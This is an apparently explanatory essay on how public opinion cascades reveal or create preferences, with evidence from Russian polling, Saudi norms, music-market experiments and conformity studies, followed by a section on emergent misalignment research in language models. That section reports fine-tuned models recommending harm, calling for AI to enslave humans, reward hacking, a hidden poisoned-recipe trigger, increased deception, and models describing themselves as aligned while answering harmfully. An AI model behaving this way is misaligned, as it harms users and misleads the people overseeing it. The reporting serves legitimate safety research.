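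One group heard that a strong and stable majority supported Putin. Another heard that only about two thirds did, and that his rating was lower than in recent years. A third group heard neither description. Everyone then said whether they supported the president. The unfavourable description reduced support by 6 to 11 points in all four surveys, while the favourable one had no significant effect in any.

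The decline could mean that people had changed their minds, or that reluctant supporters now felt safe enough to stop pretending. To distinguish these explanations, Buckley and colleagues followed the description with a list experiment in their largest survey, which had about 16,000 respondents. A woman who had only been pretending would change her answer to the direct question once she felt safer, but her count on the list should stay the same, because she would have had little reason to include Putin in the first place. If pretence explained the whole effect, the unfavourable description would therefore lower only the direct figure. But both figures fell, the direct one by 11 points and the list one by 12. The researchers conclude that people sincerely changed their views.

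Deflation does much less damage here than in the estimates of Putin's overall popularity. Suppose real support is 60% among people who hear no description and 50% among those who hear the unfavourable one, and that the list takes 15 points off both:

- Without the description: 60 − 15 = 45%
- With the description: 50 − 15 = 35%
- Difference: 45 − 35 = 10 points

Although both estimates are wrong, the difference between them is right as long as the description does not affect how carefully people count. The control lists are somewhat reassuring here, because the unfavourable description changed the average count of the other politicians by only 0.01.

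The 95% interval for the 12-point fall in the list result runs from about 4 points to about 20. If the true figure were 4, most of the 11-point fall in direct answers would have come from people who stopped pretending. The experiment makes it very likely that some people changed their minds, but it doesn't rule out that others only stopped pretending.

It is also unclear why only the unfavourable description worked. Buckley and colleagues suggest that most people already knew Putin was popular and so learned nothing from the favourable one. But they cite a survey from December 2021 in which only about 42% of Russians believed that a majority supported him, so the favourable description should have been news to many of the others. Another suggestion is that people pay more attention to bad news. Respondents do not seem to have been trying to please the researchers, since one would expect people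 under an authoritarian government to follow the favourable hint more readily.

The respondents answered moments after hearing the description, and nobody asked them again a month later. Some may have changed their minds for good, while others may have had no firm view and been swayed by the wording, like the gamblers in Slovic's experiments. Respondents also could not react to one another's answers, as participants can in experiments that rerun a whole cascade. The total effect could have been much larger if each person's loss of support had encouraged others to follow, or close to zero if opinions had drifted back within a week.

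### Deserting the ruling party

Russia also had a cascade in the more familiar direction when many supporters of Putin's party, United Russia, abandoned it in 2011 and 2012. Hale and Colton (2017) studied this in *Who Defects?* using a panel survey of people interviewed in 2008, when the party was at its strongest, and again shortly after the defections. They conclude that some supporters left because their opinion of the party had changed, and others because they saw people leaving.

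The early defectors tended to be younger and less vulnerable to pressure to fit in, as the revelation account predicts, since people with the least to lose should go first. But they also had less information of their own and relied more on watching others, which fits learning from a crowd better. Enthusiasm for democracy played no significant part in spreading the defections, so committed democrats waiting for their chance do not seem to have led the movement. The media played no significant part either, whereas in Hale's study of Crimea, television and social media helped spread the impression that everyone supported Putin.

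The 2008 answers were free of hindsight, but they were public preferences too. If a man said he supported United Russia in 2008 and deserted it in 2012, he may have changed his mind or been pretending in 2008. A panel can prove that a person's answer changed, but it must be combined with another method to show that his opinion changed.

### Support during the war

*The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments* (Elinder, Erixson and Hammar, 2026) compares surveys that the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, happened to conduct shortly before and after the 2022 invasion, in mid-February and at the end of March. Approval of Putin rose by 13 points. People also became more optimistic about the future and more hostile to the West, and fewer wanted to emigrate. The change was similar in most groups, but approval did not rise significantly in Moscow.

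A second source, the Gallup World Poll, shows a rise of 25 points between 2021 and 2022. This figure is a less reliable measure of the invasion's effect because the two surveys began more than a year apart. Gallup also switched from telephone to face-to-face interviews between them, and some people may be more guarded with an interviewer in the room.

Neither source followed the same people over time, so part of the increase could have come from opponents who left the country or stopped answering surveys. Elinder and colleagues calculate that even a million emigrants, all of them opponents of Putin, would have been less than 1% of the population. They also cite later work by Frye and colleagues, who found no significant rise in refusals to take part after the invasion. Using several indirect methods, Frye and colleagues concluded that direct polls slightly overstated support for the war but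 mostly captured what people thought.

The strongest evidence against widespread fear came in September 2022, when Putin ordered a partial mobilisation. Approval of Putin, optimism and support for the army's actions all fell, then recovered within five months. Repression had not eased, so at least some Russians were still willing to tell an interviewer that they disapproved, though this does not show that everybody was. People may also have found it safer to complain about the mobilisation because so many others were.

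Answers to less political questions offer another check. Levada found no change in people's current mood after the invasion, so the rise in approval was not part of a general tendency to give cheerful answers. The decline in the wish to emigrate is harder to interpret, because telling a pollster you want to leave may have started to sound disloyal in wartime.

Between March 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 21 points in direct answers and by 19 in the list experiments that used historical leaders. If the list method understated his support by the same amount on both dates, almost all of the rise was sincere. But the gap between direct and list estimates for Castro shrank from 22 points to 14. If the understatement of Putin's support shrank equally, the real rise was closer to 11 points, and about half of the increase in direct answers was pretence. The evidence suggests a substantial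 real increase in support, but the margins of error are too wide to establish its size.

### Choosing a design

Researchers who expect a reversal should start a panel survey before it happens, because they can't collect the first round afterward. A panel shows which people changed their answers and what they had said earlier. It is most useful if it includes questions that people who only want to look loyal could safely answer either way, such as whether petty corruption has fallen.

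A list experiment is better for estimating how much of a ruler's stated support is pretence at a given moment. It needs a placebo list in the same survey, preferably about someone roughly as popular as the ruler, in case deflation depends on popularity. It also needs many respondents. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, so a list accurate to within 10 points with 1,600 respondents would need 6,400 to be accurate to within 5. Lists are therefore a poor way to study small groups. For the 276 ralliers in Hale's panel, the margin would be about 24 points.

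A framing experiment is the best way to find out whether a belief about other people's opinions can change minds, because it randomly assigns what each respondent hears. Adding a list experiment helps to separate sincere change from greater candour, and a second interview some weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

Researchers with enough money could include the same list and the same placebo in every round of a panel. Comparing rounds would then cancel out any constant deflation, and they could use the placebo to check whether the deflation had stayed constant.

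## Testing whether the same group could have gone the other way

Researchers can run a small cascade several times side by side, though nobody can rerun the Iranian Revolution from a slightly different start. They divide people at random into separate groups, called worlds, and show each person only what earlier people in the same world chose. Random division gives every world roughly the same mix of preferences. If a cascade only reveals those preferences, the worlds should end in roughly the same place. If it creates new ones, the chance choices of the first few people should decide where each world ends. With a language model, researchers can go further and give exact copies different narrow trainings.

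In Granovetter's threshold model, public behaviour can differ even when preferences are fixed, so the clearest tests use preferences people have little reason to hide, such as their taste in pop songs.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. People could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest belonged to one of eight worlds and also saw how many times earlier people in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

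The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, each of the eight worlds listed them by popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. It also made a song's share of downloads vary more between worlds than between random groups of people who had chosen alone. Both effects were larger with the ranked list. Existing taste, measured by what people downloaded when they chose alone, still limited the results. The best songs by that measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

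High counts may have led people to try certain songs without changing what they liked, since few listeners will try 48 unknown songs. Two people with the same unchanging taste would then download different songs because they had heard different ones. The results support Salganik and colleagues' conclusion that such a market does more than add up existing preferences, but they are weaker evidence that anyone's taste changed.

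### Leads that shrink

The worlds were also still changing when the experiment ended. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the ranking among people who had chosen alone. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. With the grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 he would expect if nobody had seen any counts. With the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the expected 0.75, and it fell in one of the eight worlds.

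His explanation is that people usually follow the crowd only part of the way. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but by chance 95% of the first group to arrive choose it. If people in the second group compromise halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is then 75%. The third group compromises between 15% and 75%, so only 45% choose A, and A's overall share keeps falling.

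A faked lead in popularity tends to shrink. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking in their music market, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But when van de Rijt examined 20 pairs of songs that had swapped places, the better song was regaining ground in every pair. Among the later listeners, the best song had already overtaken the worst, narrowly in one world (75 downloads to 74) and clearly in the other (99 to 58).

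He then ran an experiment long enough to see how such a process ends. It had 5,068 participants and seven choices, such as which of two film stars would make the better presidential candidate. Among people who chose alone, between 31% and 41% picked the less popular option. Most participants saw a count that gave that option a false lead of at least 100 votes to 9, and each new choice changed the count. The first 100 people to see it picked the less popular option about half the time, so the false lead influenced them. By the end, though, in each of the seven cases, most people had picked the other option.

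The false lead lasted only when van de Rijt also restricted what people could choose. In this version, participants saw only the options that two earlier people had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the computer chose it for them. The less popular option then stayed ahead in two of the seven cases. This resembles censorship more than persuasion, because many of the people who "chose" that option were never offered the alternative.

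### Which party likes robot lawyers?

Political parties can produce more persistent differences. For *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten worlds, participants saw which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far, with the statement shown in blue for Democrats and red for Republicans. In the other two, participants answered without this information.

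Where people answered without it, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue. With it, the average gap between them more than doubled, but which party agreed more depended on the world. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while in four others the reverse was true. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another.

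The first ten people to answer had a lot to do with it. The correlation between the gap among them and the gap among everyone who came later was 0.67. The gap among people who had answered without information was a poorer guide. (The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.)

These leads did not shrink during the experiment, as Macy and colleagues intended. Participants saw which party was more supportive of a policy but not by how much, so a Democrat who disagreed with her party changed what the next person saw only if she changed which party was more supportive, whereas in the music market everyone who ignored the crowd changed the numbers shown to the next person. Macy and colleagues argue that their design is more realistic, since people usually know which party backs a policy but not by how much.

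However, existing leanings mattered much more in a second version with 2,310 people. Participants first picked a reason why their party might hold its position, then predicted which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100, and only then gave their own opinion. The opinions of people who had no information about others predicted the outcome better than those of the first ten movers, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.42. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew attention away from the crowd and towards the issue, which would mean that thinking briefly about the issue considerably weakened the early movers' influence.

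Both the songs and the issues favored the creation account. Salganik's songs were unknown, and Macy's team pretested its statements to find ones on which people had little opinion. Someone who first hears of robot lawyers in an online survey has no hidden view of them for a cascade to reveal. She probably makes up an answer on the spot, as Slovic's gamblers did, taking a cue from the words "As a Democrat" in the question. By contrast, an Iranian in 1978 had lived under the Shah for years and had probably thought about him before.

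However, the experiments left out friends, newspapers and cheering crowds, so influence may well be stronger in real life, as both research teams expect.

### Correcting beliefs about other people

Other experiments change only what people believe about everyone else's opinion. If people are hiding a view they already hold, this should change what they do in public but not what they think of the issue.

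Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tried this with 500 young married men in Riyadh, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. The men came in groups of 30, each from a single neighbourhood, and on average each man knew half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters of the men underestimated how many in their group had agreed.

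The researchers then told half of the men the true number before each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told, 23% chose the service. The share was nine points higher among those who were, and the increase came entirely from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found one.

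If the whole country had received the same information and large numbers of women had suddenly started working in offices, most Saudi men would have needed to change only their beliefs about what other men thought. An observer might still have concluded that the men had changed their own views. The researchers also checked whether men were overstating their support. In a national survey, 82% agreed when asked directly, and a list experiment put support at 80%. Artificial deflation alone could explain the gap.

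Still, allowing women to work is a modest position. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's employment, but finds markedly different patterns when the questions are about its effect on the family. Bursztyn and colleagues also did not ask the men for their own opinion again after correcting their beliefs. Sign-ups rose by about 11 points even among the 65 men who had opposed women working. Some of them may have been persuaded, but with so few men the increase could also be due to chance.

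The next experiment measured private choices as well as public ones. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Donald Trump had won the 2016 presidential vote in the metropolitan area, and Hillary Clinton had won it in the central county. Some participants read that Trump had won and others that Clinton had. They were all then offered a small cash bonus for letting the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half expected their decision to stay anonymous, and half had reason to think that other local participants might see it. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

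| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Read that Clinton won | 30 | 20 |
| Read that Trump won | 31 | 33 |

News of Trump's victory raised public donations by 13 points and left private ones almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that people who already held anti-immigrant views became more comfortable expressing them. The private figures have a margin of error of about six points, so private views may have shifted slightly, but not enough to explain most of the increase in public donations. The researchers also suggest that hearing such views more often might eventually persuade people, an effect that an experiment lasting a few minutes could not detect.

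To see how other people judge such a donation, they also had about 1,800 Democrats each divide $2 between themselves and someone who had agreed to donate. The Democrats gave more to a public donor from an area where Trump had won than to any other donor, probably because such a donor might only have been trying to fit in, so his donation was weaker evidence of what he really thought.

A court ruling can also change what people think others believe. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times around the decision. Participants saw more public support for gay marriage afterwards, but their own opinions did not shift over the five months. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court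 Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*

Rulings can change minds. In a separate experiment, Tankard and Paluck led some people to expect a favourable ruling, and those people saw the public as more supportive and became more supportive themselves. Perhaps attitudes shift briefly after someone reads about a ruling and then return to where they were. Attitudes can also become less supportive. Inverse reports a study that found that anti-gay bias rose after the ruling in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves.

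All three topics were familiar, and most participants had probably formed a view long before the studies began. That makes these topics well suited to finding hidden or stable opinions. It may also be why the results differ from those of the Putin framing experiment, in which learning that Putin had become less popular seems to have changed some people's minds.

### After the group has gone

A person may agree with a group only while she is with it. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another. The answer was obvious, but everyone who spoke before them had secretly agreed to give the same wrong one. People went along with it 37% of the time. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) describes a replication by Franzen and Mader in which the figure was 33%, or 25% when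 people earned money for correct answers. But van de Rijt points out that Asch's figure fell to 9% when just one other person gave the right answer. Their agreement looks more like reluctance to stand alone than real belief in the wrong answer.

Muzafer Sherif's earlier experiments used a question with no obvious answer. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and Sherif asked men how far it had moved. His *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* reports that someone whose estimates centred on about three inches would shift to five or six after the experimenter remarked that he was underestimating. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect*, men who judged alone settled on their own ranges, which varied from one to ten inches, but in a group their estimates converged. When they judged alone again, they kept to the group's standard.

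The men had no reason to hide how far they thought a light had moved, so the group seems to have created a lasting standard.

Even so, a group could not make people accept just any standard. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif planted people who gave estimates far from those groups normally reach, then replaced the members over several "generations". The more arbitrary the planted standard was, the less people conformed to it.

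Changes in judgments of faces are less durable. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, had Chinese students rate the attractiveness of 280 women's faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, the students saw what was supposedly the average rating from 200 others. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. Their ratings moved towards the group's, but the effect lasted no more than three days.

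Politeness can't explain an effect that lasted three days, because the group was no longer there to please, so the students' private judgments probably did change for a while. They may then have gone back to their own taste, whereas Sherif's men had little to go back to. Or the students may have forgotten the 280 averages within a week. Outside a laboratory, people meet the same group again. The Leipzig demonstrations took place every Monday, so an effect that faded in days could have been renewed each week.

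### When the first movers matter

The first movers matter most when people would otherwise be almost evenly divided. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a rule by comparing two numbers. One is the difference in appeal, or how much more often people choose one option than the other when both are equally popular. The other is how much an option's chance of being chosen jumps when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead.

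Suppose 45% of people would choose A and 55% would choose B if the two were equally popular, a difference of 10 points. If the jump is 20 points, A attracts 35% when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead, so it can stay ahead once it gets there by luck. If the jump is only 6 points, A attracts 48% when it is just ahead, and its lead disappears.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 items from three experiments, including Macy's and van de Rijt's. The jump was larger than the difference in appeal for 28 items, and for 27 of these the less appealing side finished ahead in at least one world. This happened for only 5 of the other 29. They used the same data to estimate the jumps and count the outcomes, but found similar results when they used separate data for each.

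By this reasoning, a reversal is more likely to have created new preferences when the question was new, people were evenly split, and they mainly knew which side was winning. It is more likely to have revealed hidden preferences when most people already leaned the same way, had thought about the matter, and could still see the alternative. Such a majority can stay hidden for years, as in Riyadh, but a chance early lead for the other side is unlikely to change its members' minds.

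Chance early moves may matter for one issue in an uprising but not for another. In East Germany, young people had turned heavily against the ruling party by the spring of 1989, so a few early marchers supporting it instead would probably not have won them back. But opinion on unification was still almost evenly divided that November, so even a modest pull towards whichever side seemed to be winning could have mattered. Nobody measured that pull, however, and the opening of the Wall and Kohl's plan were much more than chance early moves.

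## Establishing what changed in a language model after narrow training

In the experiments that first showed emergent misalignment, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues compared copies of the same language model that had each received different narrow training. They published the results in February 2025 and then in Nature in January 2026.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also rated its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, at 40 out of 100. It refused a request for a napalm recipe, but when researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, some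 answers recommended taking expired medication or called for AI to enslave humans.

After narrow training, the model gave misaligned answers to eight questions 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is the fairer estimate, and it is still far above the original GPT-4o's rate, which was near zero.

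### The same code for a different reason

Betley's team trained other copies on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the usual questions.

The security class is the more informative control because the model learned to write exactly the same code, so the code alone can't explain the harmful answers. Betley's team suggested that the difference comes from what the code implies about its author. A programmer who writes flawed code for a teacher is being helpful, but one who slips it into a customer's website without saying so is probably malicious.

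In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on a task to get a good score, could also lead to broader misalignment. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced this broader misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies the same idea to Betley's insecure code by adding an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaving it out afterwards. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

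These methods remove less misalignment than results from the usual questions suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested the security-class control with questions worded to resemble the training examples. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the control's data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero. The original control result holds up better in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%.

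Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task. A model may therefore give few misaligned answers on a standard test only because the test lacks the cue that triggers them.

### How suddenly the change comes

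Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied when misalignment appears during training. They kept a model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that could push the model's activations along only one direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), models from several families and of several sizes learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

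Schreiber and Goldstein also found a late, sharp change. They saved copies of each model during a run of about 40 steps, with 128 examples per step. One large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no significant misalignment through the first 8 steps, or about 1,000 examples, although in one run it had already learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated quickly. But when they used reckless medical advice instead of code, misalignment appeared earlier in learning, after models had learned only about 39% of the task.

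The jump has not always reappeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the Turner team's method on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. They saw a single spike in the adapter's direction near step 200, but misaligned answers did not rise at the same time, and the spike did not recur when they repeated the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most of their runs misalignment rose fairly steadily as models got better at predicting the training examples.

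Scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt. In the standard test, a second language model, called the judge, rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. If every answer fell from 35 to 25, the misalignment rate would jump from 0% to 100%. Even a real jump would not show whether the disposition was hidden or new, just as a sudden jump in turnout did not show whether people were hidden opponents or converts.

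### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of what the training does:

1. **It uncovers a latent character.** In pretraining, a model learns to write as many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Insecure code given without a warning is more typical of those, so training on it moves the assistant towards them.
2. **It installs a new disposition.** The examples teach a general habit, such as harming the user, which then spreads beyond code.
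3. **It erodes safety training.** New training overwrites some of the earlier training that made the model harmless, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
4. **It damages the ability to keep characters apart.** The model mixes up what a helpful assistant would say with what other characters would say.

The training revealed hidden preferences if it uncovered a character, and created new ones if it installed a disposition. Erosion is harder to classify, because the harmful answers would come from pretraining but might not reflect any particular tendency to cause harm. If the answers come from confusion, the fourth explanation, the model may have had no settled disposition before or after the training.

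Some good evidence supports erosion. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), as expected if they had more safety training to lose. But a model that starts with a high score also has more room to drop. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design led to misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers, and training on toilet humour led to misalignment in 4.5%. Zhang's team found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum, though the most downvoted answers produced more.

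Yet erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation. A model that had only lost its safety training should have given Betley's team the napalm recipe. The team also found that the code-trained models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models trained to accept harmful requests. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the effect also appears in models without safety training. When OpenAI rewarded its o3-mini model for wrong answers, the effect was strongest in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, which therefore had less safety training to erode.

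OpenAI favours the view that narrow training brings out a latent character, partly because it found an internal pattern that is already present after pretraining and becomes more active in misaligned models. Zhang and colleagues offer weaker support. They could predict 20–50% of the variation in a model's later scores across different questions from its activations before fine-tuning. But they point out that if the earlier model fully determined these scores, different training sets would produce nearly the same scores on each question, and they did not.

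An experiment with recipes is strong evidence that narrow training can create new associations in a model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. It is hard to see how pretraining could have linked fishing trips to malice, so the fine-tuning must have created that link. The malicious character it triggers could still have come from pretraining.

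### Persona-model collapse

The fourth explanation comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), which proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a language model's "persona model", perhaps while also moving the assistant towards a darker character. The persona model is the internal machinery that the language model uses to represent characters, tell them apart and stay in one.

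The study tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on Betley's secure code and one fine-tuned on his insecure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role it answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each, giving 30,000 answers per version.

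Two measures summarise the answers. The first, **susceptibility**, is how much the answers differ between characters. For each question, Costa and Vicente average each character's ten answers and take the standard deviation of those averages across characters. They then average the standard deviations over all questions. If two characters' averages on a question move from 2 and 4 to 0 and 5, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.5.

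**Robustness** is how consistently a character repeats its answers. It equals 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repetitions. If that average rises from 0.1 to 0.4, robustness falls 75%, from 10 to 2.5.

Insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average, with increases of 37% to 112% in the four models. It reduced robustness by 75% on average. The characters had moved towards the ends of the scale, and each had become less consistent. GPT-4o provides the cleanest comparison, because its answers to ordinary questions remained coherent:

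| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score (0–100) | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Coherence score (0–100) | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Answers of 0 or 5 on the moral questions | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Cases, out of 3,000, where a character's repeated answers differed by at least 4 points | 0 | 2 | 109 |

Costa and Vicente checked whether the models had simply become less capable. None of the four lost detectable accuracy on a general knowledge test. All three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 attempts to look up a number in a table, so they could still follow the questionnaire's instructions. A personality questionnaire gave similar results for GPT-4o, with susceptibility rising by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code.

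Training on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice had smaller effects. In two Qwen models, it raised susceptibility by 4–16%, though several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error. Robustness fell by 38–47%, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice. Costa and Vicente trained these models more gently, which may partly explain the smaller effects.

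They also used the participation ratio to measure how many directions in Qwen3's activations carried the differences between 1,000 characters as it read their descriptions. If the differences are spread evenly over four directions, the ratio is 4. If one direction carries 70% of the variance and three others carry 10% each, it is 1 / (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Moving every character equally towards villainy would have left the ratio unchanged. But across all 94 layers this excess averaged only half a percentage point, and each version was trained only once.

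The loss of robustness is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60% on average. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general. Qwen3 became badly incoherent on ordinary questions after fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code. Susceptibility is also an ambiguous sign of collapse, since it rises when characters grow further apart, which could mean that the model distinguishes them better. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of nuance, and GPT-4o's extreme answers support this interpretation.

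Researchers had the original models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight nasty characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. These characters scored low on care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly scored high on both, and on other moral values. This is the researchers' best argument that the training didn't simply switch the models to a villain. But a deceitful villain might also claim to care about others, so the questionnaire can't rule one out.

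Nobody has yet shown that the collapse in a model's range of characters causes its harmful answers. To test this, Costa and Vicente suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while using a second training objective to preserve that range. If the model still became misaligned, collapse would be a side effect. They do not claim that collapse is the only thing happening in the model.

### Checking that the change is real

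The choice of judge and cut-off rule can more than triple the reported rate of misaligned answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many judges are also given leading instructions, such as "I am worried it might be harmful". A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come from the scoring rather than the models. It is safer to compare copies of a model that one judge scored by the same rules.

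The basic effect in GPT-4o still appears when a copy trained on insecure code is compared with one trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein made this comparison, and the insecure copy did worse on all six of their tests, including by 23 percentage points on deception and 13 on their own alignment test. They also asked models to finish neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

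But only 2 of the 12 open models tested became misaligned in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, so a model unaffected by one kind of example may still be affected by another. The medical results are less surprising, though, because bad medical advice is already close to the test's questions about harm.

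Rao and colleagues found that a difference in answer length had made a model's misalignment look superficial and its cure permanent. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote the safe answers to a similar length, the model could become misaligned again.

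The study's result comes from one model and mostly from one subject, and the study did reproduce the original misalignment. The result is mainly a warning about how to interpret reversals. For example, OpenAI reports realigning GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Anyone who takes such a quick recovery as a sign that the old character was there all along should first check what else differed between the two sets of examples.

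### Asking the model about itself

Betley's model rated its own alignment as poor, which might suggest that misaligned models can identify their own misalignment. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful example. They then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI.

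Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned AI every time. Yet the versions trained on bad legal or security advice were among the most harmful of the six. When sampled ten times per question, both gave at least one harmful answer to more than 90% of questions.

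The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers from pairs. The model trained on financial advice picked out 99% of its very harmful answers. The model trained on insecure code picked out 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones.

A model's description of itself is therefore even weaker evidence than a revolutionary's memoir. A model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself malicious without any access to its own workings, because the character would say so. A model that behaves harmfully but claims to be aligned is not necessarily lying, either. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the model's activations represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment along almost unrelated directions, so training may change one much more than the other.

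### One misalignment or several

If narrow training always brought out the same malicious persona, misaligned models should misbehave in similar ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the same subject as the training and compared each model with its original version. Their scale runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result, so an increase from 10% to 28% scores 0.2, because it covers 18 of the 90 percentage points by which the rate could have risen.

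Among the fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical scores on Betley's eight questions, but in 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero across models on the eight questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18. Deception rose at least slightly in every model and was the biggest change for 9 of the 13 datasets.

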